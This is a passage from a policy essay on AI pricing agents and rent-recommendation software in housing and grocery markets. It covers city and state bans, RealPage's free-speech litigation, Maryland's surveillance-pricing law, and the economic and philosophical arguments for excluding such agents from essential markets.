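| Seattle | July 2025 | Specified coordinating services | Private parties have sued | $7,500 per violation |
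| New York State | December 2025 | Software that recommends rents using several landlords' data | Attorney general and private parties | Triple damages in private suits |
| Minneapolis | March 2026 | Software that uses rivals' non-public data | Tenants | – |

Morgan Lewis does not say whether the ordinances in Philadelphia, Providence, Jersey City and Seattle also cover public data, and it lists no penalty for Minneapolis. If a city's ban covers only non-public data, two landlords can each run an agent that reads the other's advertised rents online. Such a ban may also fail to prevent some of the harm from older programs such as LRO, which did not automatically pool private leases.

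The penalties can be far larger than the estimated harm. San Francisco may count each month of use in each flat as a separate violation, so a landlord with 200 flats could owe up to $2.4 million for a year. By Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $24.90 per flat per month, the same tenants would have overpaid by about $60,000. With a fixed penalty, tenants also don't have to estimate what the rent would have been without the software. In New York, triple damages on the same estimate would come to about $900 a flat for a year, and a tenant would first have to prove the overcharge.

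### The first lawsuits

The first lawsuits under the city bans were filed in July and August 2026. Providence sued Audubon Capital Partners, alleging that it used a dynamic pricing system to coordinate rents at the 95 Lofts building. Tenants brought the other suits that Morgan Lewis describes, against Greystar in San Francisco and Philadelphia, UDR in San Diego and Seattle, Essex in Seattle, and Willow Bridge in Philadelphia. Two of these suits also name RealPage as a defendant, and the Essex suit names both RealPage and its competitor Yardi.

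Whether a landlord has violated a ban will depend largely on dates. Software companies have been removing rivals' non-public data from their products, and many of the bans apply even to software that a landlord bought before they took effect. A landlord may therefore have broken the law one month and complied the next without changing supplier. A RealPage subscription does not prove a violation, because each building may have used a different version or different settings. Morgan Lewis advises landlords to record which product each building used, what data it drew on, and when they switched off particular features.

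### RealPage's free-speech cases

RealPage has also challenged two of the bans in court, arguing that they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It dropped its case against Berkeley, California, on 14 January 2026 and cannot refile it, so that case will not settle whether such bans violate the First Amendment.

The New York case has progressed further. RealPage filed its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) ten days before the law took effect. The company argued that the state was banning advice, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*. The attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and does not affect protected speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

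On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the clause that bars landlords from setting rents based on these recommendations. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the court treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software produces them. A law that restricts commercial speech must reasonably fit its purpose, and the court thought RealPage would probably show that this clause did not. The court called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

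The order blocks the clause that treats following a recommendation as an agreement. The clause on helping landlords agree not to compete appears to remain in force, but anyone enforcing it again faces the problem of proving an agreement. The order may not stop tenants from suing, because it restrains the attorney general and tenants were not parties to the case, although another judge could adopt the same reasoning.

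New York has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has opposed the request (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Bans limited to non-public data may survive free-speech challenges more easily, because they cover less ordinary advice. A ban on agents that post prices themselves might also be easier to defend, since such agents advise nobody, but the New York ruling does not settle that. In October 2025 the same court dismissed a retail association's free-speech challenge to New York's personal-data label, according to Orrick's *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law* (2025).

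### What Maryland's grocery law leaves alone

Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act took effect on 1 October 2026. It covers food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and companies that arrange grocery deliveries. These businesses may not use personal data to set a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, points out that the pricing ban does not cover sweets, soft drinks, hot food and ice cream, because they are taxable. A separate clause stops the same businesses from using data about characteristics such as race to deny shoppers an advantage that others get.

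The pricing ban has nine exemptions. For example, shops may still vary prices with local supply and demand, or offer special prices to subscribers, members of a loyalty programme that anyone can join, and shoppers who agree to provide data in return.

These exemptions allow much of what the law seems meant to stop. For example, the supermarket that used loyalty-card records to set egg prices could apparently get the same result by listing eggs at $4.50 and sending a $1 coupon through its loyalty programme to shoppers who compare prices.

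Maryland's law does not affect the two supermarkets that tacitly keep eggs at $5, because every shopper pays the same. A Maryland supermarket may change its prices every minute, track competitors' websites, and let an autonomous agent set the shelf price, as long as it does not use personal data to charge anyone more. According to DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026), retail and technology groups argued that the law could discourage markdowns on food about to expire. That seems unlikely for shelf markdowns, which are available to every shopper and need no personal data.

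The original bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026), would have restricted agents more by barring large food shops from changing prices within a business day in response to demand or other factors, except for promotions and other temporary discounts. An agent could not have raised prices during the day, though a shop might have matched a competitor's lower price by calling the cut a temporary discount. The agent could still have set new prices every night, and Perth's fuel retailers learned to coordinate even under a stricter daily rule.

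Only the attorney general can enforce the Maryland law, and must first give a business 45 days to correct a violation. A business that does so pays nothing. Otherwise it can be fined up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeating one. The attorney general's office said it would need another lawyer and a technologist, at a cost of about $325,000 a year. The state's budget analysts were not sure there would be enough complaints to justify the extra staff.

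### Shelf labels, drug stores and broader bills

New Jersey has gone further than Maryland by restricting equipment as well as data. Its law, signed on 23 July 2026, bans prices based on personal data and bars stores for one year from introducing electronic shelf labels while a state agency studies their effects. Stores that already have the labels may keep using them, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). A store without them can still let an agent choose the next day's prices and have staff print paper tags overnight.

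New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June 2026. It would ban individual prices based on data traceable to a person or device, and would require companies to disclose when an algorithm changes their prices automatically (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). Legislators left digital price tags legal (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by 19 November, when business groups were urging her to veto it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). Advocates told Smalley they feared she might sign it but weaken its wording.

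Several other proposals were pending in May 2026. An Illinois bill, SB 2255, would ban digital price displays in large grocery stores. California's AB 2564 would ban surveillance pricing by all retailers, with penalties of up to $12,500 per violation. Two New York bills, S8616 and A9396, would ban it in grocery and drug stores (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026, *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*). A bill in Congress would bar food stores from using electronic labels to adjust prices based on shoppers' personal information. Unless passed, the federal bill lapses in early January 2027, and the New York bills lapse when the state's legislative session ends.

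As described, none of these proposals would stop two chains' agents from tracking each other's websites. The drug-store bills would also have little effect on prescription prices, because American pharmacies set few of those prices themselves.

### How to measure what a ban did

Maryland's law had been in force for only two months by early December 2026, and every rent ban in the table except San Francisco's had been in force for less than two years. Simply comparing rents before and after a ban would also reveal little. Suppose a ban removed the whole 1.4% overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, and a third of a city's flats had used the software. The average rent would fall by less than 0.5%, or about $8 on a rent of $1,800. If half the landlords ignored the ban, the fall would be about $4. Changes in local jobs or new construction could easily hide an effect that small.

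Researchers would do better to compare buildings in cities with similar housing markets. For example, rents in a city with a ban might rise by 3% in buildings that used the software and by 4% in similar buildings that did not, while in a comparable city without a ban the increases might be 3.5% and 3.7%. Rents in buildings with the software rose 1 percentage point less than in the other buildings in the first city and 0.2 points less in the second, so the ban's estimated effect is to reduce rent growth by 0.8 points. This would underestimate the effect if other landlords in the first city lowered their rents to compete.

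The rents should come from new leases, after discounts. If all leases last one year and start dates are spread evenly, then six months after the ban begins, half the tenants will still be paying rents set before it, and the average across all tenants will show only half the change. Advertised rents could also mislead because they leave out discounts. Renewals need a separate comparison because the software recommended those rents too. Occupancy would help explain a fall in rents, which suggests more competition if buildings are fuller and weak demand if they are emptier.

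The study would also need evidence of when each landlord stopped using the banned software. The records that Morgan Lewis advises landlords to keep would show this, and the tenants' lawsuits may make some of them public.

RealPage's federal settlement makes the bans' effects harder to measure. Since November 2025 the company has been changing its use of pooled data across the country, so cities without a ban are no longer an unaffected comparison. The cleanest evidence would come from the period between each ban and the settlement, which was about 13 months in San Francisco and about nine in Philadelphia. New York's and Minneapolis's bans took effect after the settlement.

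Maryland's law would be easier to study because it covers only some shops and products. Researchers could compare shops just above and just below 15,000 square feet, or untaxed bread and taxed soft drinks in the same shop. They would need the prices shoppers paid after coupons. Both comparisons would miss the effect if a chain dropped personalised prices for all its shops and products to keep things simple. Such a study would measure the harm from personalised pricing, not from collusion.

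### Wording a true exclusion

A legislature that wanted to keep pricing agents out of groceries would need a different kind of law. Here are three possible versions:

- An approval rule: "A grocer may not let software change a price unless a person has approved the new price."
- A full ban: "A grocer may not use software to set or recommend a price."
- An input rule: "A grocer may not use software to set or recommend a price if it uses competitors' prices or estimates what customers will pay. Software may lower a price because the grocer's own stock is about to expire."

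| Practice | Approval rule | Full ban | Input rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet adds 25% to the cost | Allowed if a person approves the price | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A spreadsheet takes one cent off a rival's price | Allowed if a person approves the price | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A manager follows an AI recommendation | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the AI uses rivals' prices or estimates demand |
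| An agent marks down expiring yoghurt by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An agent only lowers prices, to match a rival | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the full ban would exclude pricing agents without exception, and it would also make it illegal for a corner shop to set prices with a spreadsheet. In the United States, its ban on recommendations would probably face the same free-speech challenge as New York's rent law. That ban would also be hard to enforce. If a manager asked a chatbot on her phone what to charge for milk and typed in the price herself, an inspector would find no pricing software on the shop's computers.

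The approval rule avoids these problems but may change very little. A supermarket with 20,000 products might change 900 prices a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them properly would take one person seven and a half hours, so managers would be tempted to approve them all with one click. Legislators could require a written reason for each acceptance, as RealPage did for rejections.

An agent that can only lower prices can still help keep them high. Suppose the owners of the two milk shops each set a price of 10 every morning, and each has an agent that can only cut the price to match a cut by the other shop. If one owner drops to 9, the other shop's agent does the same, so each shop still has an even chance of winning the customer but earns 4.5 on average instead of 5. Neither owner therefore has a reason to cut. An exemption for price cuts therefore has to depend on the reason for the cut.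 The yoghurt exemption is workable because an inspector can check an expiry date.

The input rule handles most of these cases sensibly, but it is a conduct rule, so an agent that meets its conditions may stay in the market. A grocer could also evade it by having a language model study competitors' prices and past sales and then write a fixed list of prices for the next month.

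## The arguments for and against exclusion

It is possible to accept most of the reasons for keeping pricing agents out of essential markets and still reject the ban. The strongest version of the case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers of essential goods cannot walk away when all sellers raise their prices.
2. Overcharges on these goods fall hardest on the poor.
3. Pricing agents can raise prices without any agreement between sellers.
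4. Authorities can seldom detect such pricing, and can hardly ever prove that it is unlawful.
5. Buyers would lose little if people or simple rules set the prices instead.
6. The law should therefore keep agents out of these markets until someone shows that they are safe.

Advocates usually defend only parts of this. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* (2026), a think-tank paper about rents in Chicago, comes closest to defending all of it. It argues that competition law suits human conspiracies better than software, that vendors use trade secrecy to keep regulators from seeing how they calculate rents, and that tenants have no right to learn whether an algorithm influenced their rent. The institute would allow software that uses competitors' non-public data only if the city licensed it and an independent auditor certified that it could not produce coordinated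 prices. Failing that, it would support an outright ban like San Francisco's. The American Economic Liberties Project's *A New Culprit in the Housing Crisis* (2024) describes shared rent software as a cartel that exploits a legal loophole, and also objects to recommendations based on public data.

Both organisations are writing about software that landlords share. The researchers who want sellers to certify reasoning agents would cover separate agents too, but their requirement would apply in every market, not only those for essentials.

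### Why necessities might be different

The argument for exclusion assumes that buyers cannot walk away, which is true of housing or food as a whole but not of a single landlord or shop. Buyers' need for a good also affects the size of the harm more than its likelihood, since in the logit model necessity made coordination more profitable but hardly easier to sustain. Defenders of exclusion can accept this, because a larger possible loss is a reason for more caution even if its probability stays the same.

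Supporters of exclusion can also appeal to an older argument about which goods a society should leave to the market. Economists usually advise governments to help the poor with money and leave prices alone. James Tobin accepted much of this advice. According to Dimand (2003), he favoured cash payments that shrink as income rises, as Milton Friedman did, but also wanted goods essential to life and citizenship to be distributed equally outside the market. In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), Tobin called this view "specific egalitarianism". It holds that certain scarce goods should be shared less unequally than the money to buy them.

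Martin Weitzman, in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1977), worked out when an equal ration would serve need better than a market. A ration ignores differences in need, while a market lets income influence who gets the good. In his model, with a fixed supply, the market does better if

2 × (variance of purchases among people with the same income) > variance of purchases among everyone

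Suppose the variance of heating-fuel purchases is 4 among people with the same income. The market does better than a ration if the variance in the whole population is less than twice that, for example 6. If incomes are so unequal that it is 10, the ration does better. A higher market price also favours rationing, because income then has more influence on who can buy. Weitzman notes that Tobin stressed how much depends on how readily supply responds, since a ration may discourage producers from making more.

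These arguments are about whether a good should go to whoever pays its price. Under a ban on pricing agents it still would, but a manager would choose the price.

The philosopher Debra Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, gives a reason that fits the proposal better. She calls a market noxious when it does badly on at least one of four counts: buyers or sellers know too little or have others act for them, some buyers or sellers are extremely vulnerable, the market does extreme harm to individuals, or it undermines people's ability to deal with each other as equals. Her examples of vulnerability include urgently needed goods with few suppliers, which would cover medicine in a town with two pharmacies. She also mentions a famine in Bangladesh, where the price of rice rose beyond what the poor could pay while richer households received rice from their tenants as rent.

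On this view, a tenant who cannot afford to move is as vulnerable to overcharging by a manager as by a pricing agent. Satz's argument therefore supports protecting the tenant from overcharging, whoever sets the rent. Her concern about weak information gives some support for telling tenants when software set their rent, but that would not require keeping the software out of the market. She also values exchanges in which nobody has to beg, and a tenant who must plead with a manager for a lower rent may be more dependent than one who is offered a posted price.

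The Roosevelt Institute raises a different concern about who sets the price, asking whether elected representatives or private code should govern the housing market. This is a good argument for public oversight, but not for preferring a landlord's manager to software, since the manager is not elected either.

Satz thinks that regulating a noxious market is often better than blocking it, and that the remedy should fit the problem. Where the problem is vulnerability, she suggests redistributing income or creating alternatives to the market. In *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (2023), she counts price gouging in disaster areas as a case of highly unequal market power, but warns that bans often drive a market underground. She means bans on selling something altogether. A ban on pricing agents is milder, but managers could also evade it by consulting chatbots in secret.

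### Helping the poor with money or price caps

The claim that overcharges fall hardest on the poor is correct as a proportion of spending, but richer households lose more dollars. Based on American food spending in 2024, removing a 1% overcharge would save a household in the poorest fifth about $55 a year and one in the richest fifth about $170. Buildings that use rent-pricing software are newer and more luxurious than average, so the poorest tenants seldom pay the overcharge directly, although tenants who leave those buildings may push up rents elsewhere.

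If the aim is to help the poor, cash looks better targeted. Satz recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a government responds to a petrol shortage by giving every family petrol coupons and forbidding their sale. A poor family without a car would rather have groceries, and a rich family would gladly buy its coupons, so letting them trade helps both. The government could get the same result by letting the price rise, taxing the increase and giving the revenue to the poor.

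Taxing sellers' gains and giving cash to poor families works when the price rises because petrol is scarce. If sellers have coordinated, the government would have to work out how much of the price was an overcharge before taxing that amount. Without the tax, cash helps poor families pay the overcharge but leaves the sellers with the proceeds, so income support is not a substitute for competition.

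Cash transfers also fail to account for differences in need. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) proves that income tax alone is enough for optimal redistribution under three strong conditions. People's tastes must not affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them or how much society wants to help them, and must be unrelated to their earning ability. Medicines break the first condition. Of two people with the same low income, the one who needs an expensive drug has less left for everything else, so an extra dollar is worth more to her. An income tax treats them the same, but a subsidy on the drug helps her. In the paper's model, the best policy often subsidises small purchases of a good and taxes large ones.

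A price cap would protect buyers whether a person or software sets the price. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018), in *Redistribution through Markets*, found that price controls can be the best policy when people on the same side of a market are very unequal, even though the controls cause rationing. But a regulator has to know sellers' costs, because a cap below cost would cause shortages.

The best reply from defenders of exclusion is that the authority considering it may not have these powers. A city cannot redesign the income tax, and Illinois law forbids rent control, so Chicago may be able to regulate software when it cannot regulate rents. But Chicago could still allow more building. *Apartment Pricing in the Era of AI, Algorithms, and Big Data* (McQuade, 2025) cites Minneapolis, where the housing stock grew 12% in the five years after the city ended single-family zoning. Rents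 rose 1% there and 14% in Minnesota as a whole. The zoning change may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is about nine times the average overcharge economists have estimated for rent software.

### People and simple rules in the agents' place

There is now little doubt that agents can raise prices without an agreement, at least in simulated markets. Doane and colleagues object that this coordination breaks down when sellers differ modestly in patience, data or software. They add that it would hardly be worth sustaining in apartment markets, where the overcharge is far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. They accept that it can affect prices more in fuel markets, where a station can serve the customers its rival drives away. Supporters of exclusion can answer that some pairings of different models still kept prices high, and that a seller now needs only a few sentences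 of instructions to set up an agent.

A stronger objection is that people would keep some prices high anyway. Perth's fuel companies and Chile's pharmacies kept prices high without agents, and in the allergy-drug model a fast fixed pricing rule was enough to do the same. Exclusion would remove only the part of an overcharge that agents add, and some of that would remain if sellers switched to software just outside the legal definition, such as a fixed rule written by a language model.

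Defenders of exclusion point out that an inspector does not need to estimate the competitive price to check whether software is posting a shop's prices. This is an advantage over having to prove collusion, but a much smaller one if the ban also covers pricing advice from software, because advice leaves little trace in the shop.

Autonomous pricing may bring little benefit to a large chain, which can pay staff to set prices, but it may matter more to the chain's smaller competitors. If a shop has 2,000 products and its owner spends 30 seconds a week pricing each one, the work takes almost 17 hours. A chain with 500 similar shops can do that work once at head office, which comes to two minutes per shop. Defenders of exclusion could propose exempting small sellers or letting them use a fixed markup over cost, which takes far less time. But in a village with two independent shops, an exemption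 for small sellers would cover the whole market.

Excluding pricing agents "until someone shows that they are safe" puts the burden of proof on sellers. This is reasonable in one respect, because sellers have the instructions, the data and the agent. However, human managers do not have to prove in advance that they will compete. No available test can show how an agent will behave with every combination of rivals, so a temporary exclusion could easily become permanent.

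### Comparing the two errors

A legislator who has to decide before the evidence is complete can make two mistakes. She can keep out agents that would have done no harm, in which case buyers lose whatever the agents would have saved them. Or she can admit agents that raise prices, in which case buyers overpay until someone notices. Exclusion is the better choice if

p × h > b + e

Here p is the probability that agents raise prices above what buyers would otherwise pay, h is the size of that increase, b is the value of the benefits lost, and e is the cost of enforcement. b includes any expected saving from agents charging less than the people who replace them.

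The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that for every $1,000 of goods at competitive prices, agents would add $50 if they coordinated, and managers with simple rules would add $30. Then h is the difference, $20. If p is 50%, exclusion saves buyers $10 on average. If it also costs $6 in lost benefits and $2 in enforcement, its net benefit is $2. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

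| Illustrative input | Low | Middle | High | Net gain from exclusion at the low value | Net gain at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that agents raise prices (p) | 20% | 50% | 80% | −$4 | +$8 |
| Increase over what replaces them (h) | $0 | $20 | $50 | −$8 | +$17 |
| Benefits lost (b) | $2 | $6 | $12 | +$6 | −$4 |
| Enforcement (e) | $1 | $2 | $4 | +$3 | $0 |

The result depends on h, how much more buyers would pay with the agents than with the managers who would replace them. If the managers would compete fully, h is $50 and exclusion is clearly the better choice. Exclusion is the worse choice if the managers would keep prices as high as the agents would, because h is then zero, even if the agents are certain to charge too much.

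Unfortunately, h is also the hardest input to estimate from the evidence. The German fuel study comes closest, because it compares margins before and after stations apparently adopted software. The 28% rise in margins it found is just under 2% of the pump price in the earlier example. The rent estimate of 1.4% compares joint with individual pricing, but landlords without software might still coordinate by telephone. Most of the 5.2% for allergy medicines would remain under a ban that allowed fast fixed rules. The 22% from simulated two-seller markets compares agents' prices with the competitive price, not with prices set by human managers. The American Economic Liberties Project cites overcharges of 12% in Phoenix and 13% in Tucson. If those figures were right and typical, exclusion would be far better than allowing the agents, but they are about nine times the economists' average for rents.

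Evasion reduces both the saving to buyers and the benefits lost through exclusion. Suppose half of all sellers switch to software that falls outside the definition but has the same effects on prices. If competing sellers switch together, perhaps because they share a vendor, the saving falls to $5 and the lost benefits to $3, which leaves exclusion only breaking even. If sellers in two-seller markets switch independently, both switch in only a quarter of markets. Where prices rise only when both sellers use the software, as the German study found for fuel, the saving is then $7.50 and exclusion is $2.50 ahead.

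Giving extra weight to poor buyers raises both the saving from avoiding expected overcharges and the benefits lost through exclusion, because the same people pay the overcharge and enjoy the benefits. Counting their dollars double raises the saving to $20 and the lost benefits to $12. Enforcement still costs $2, so the net benefit of exclusion grows from $2 to $6. If the lost benefits were larger than the saving, the same weighting would strengthen the case against exclusion.

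### Narrower rules

One compromise is to let an agent cut prices by itself but require a person to approve each increase, so that a manager could stop a sudden jump. The value of this check depends largely on whether managers would reject any increases, and estimates of how often landlords follow RealPage's recommendations vary widely. The rule would also make a price cut harder to undo, so agents might cut less often, as German filling stations did under the noon rule.

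Banning pooled competitor data would sacrifice fewer benefits than exclusion. McQuade favours this approach because it targets private data in shared algorithms and spares features useful to businesses and consumers. The ban would not affect separate agents that watch public prices. Doane and colleagues think it could raise rents, because landlords in their model compete harder when they share occupancy data. They compare such data to knowing where customers live. If a shop offers a discount only to people who live near its rival, the rival has to match it, and average prices fall. They criticise the RealPage settlement for restricting the recent and local data that this kind of competition depends on.

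A legislature could instead exclude agents only where few sellers compete locally. The German fuel study gives this some support. Margins in its small markets rose only if every station adopted the software, but excluding one station in each pair might not be enough, because a seller that reprices faster than its rival can raise both prices without coordination. Counting sellers can also mislead. McQuade cites a Seattle ZIP code where ten firms managed 70% of the flats and all ten used RealPage. A rule about local concentration would have to count software suppliers as well as landlords.

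The Roosevelt Institute would also require landlords to justify publicly any algorithmic rent increase above a threshold tied to, say, inflation or local incomes. Such an increase could prompt the city to speed up an audit. This could expose a sudden jump, but not a rent that had been too high for years. The institute would also penalise software whose recommendations to different owners moved together more than local conditions could explain. An auditor would need a good model of those conditions, because better information about demand also makes rents move together.

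A temporary ban with a review date limits the harm from a mistake, if the review can detect it. In the illustrative figures, a permanent ban is worth $2 per $1,000 of goods. If the legislature could first learn whether agents raise prices, it would ban them only if they do, in which case the ban is worth $20 − $8 = $12. There is a 50% chance of that, so the informed policy is worth $6 on average. But once a ban removes every agent from a market, that market no longer produces evidence about their effects. Legislators could avoid this by applying the ban to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar towns, and recording transaction prices and software use in all of them, starting a year before the ban.

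They would also have to decide whether the ban expires or continues if the review is inconclusive, which is likely when the effect is only 1% or 2% of the price. That decision determines whether supporters have to produce the evidence to renew the ban or sellers have to produce the evidence to end it.
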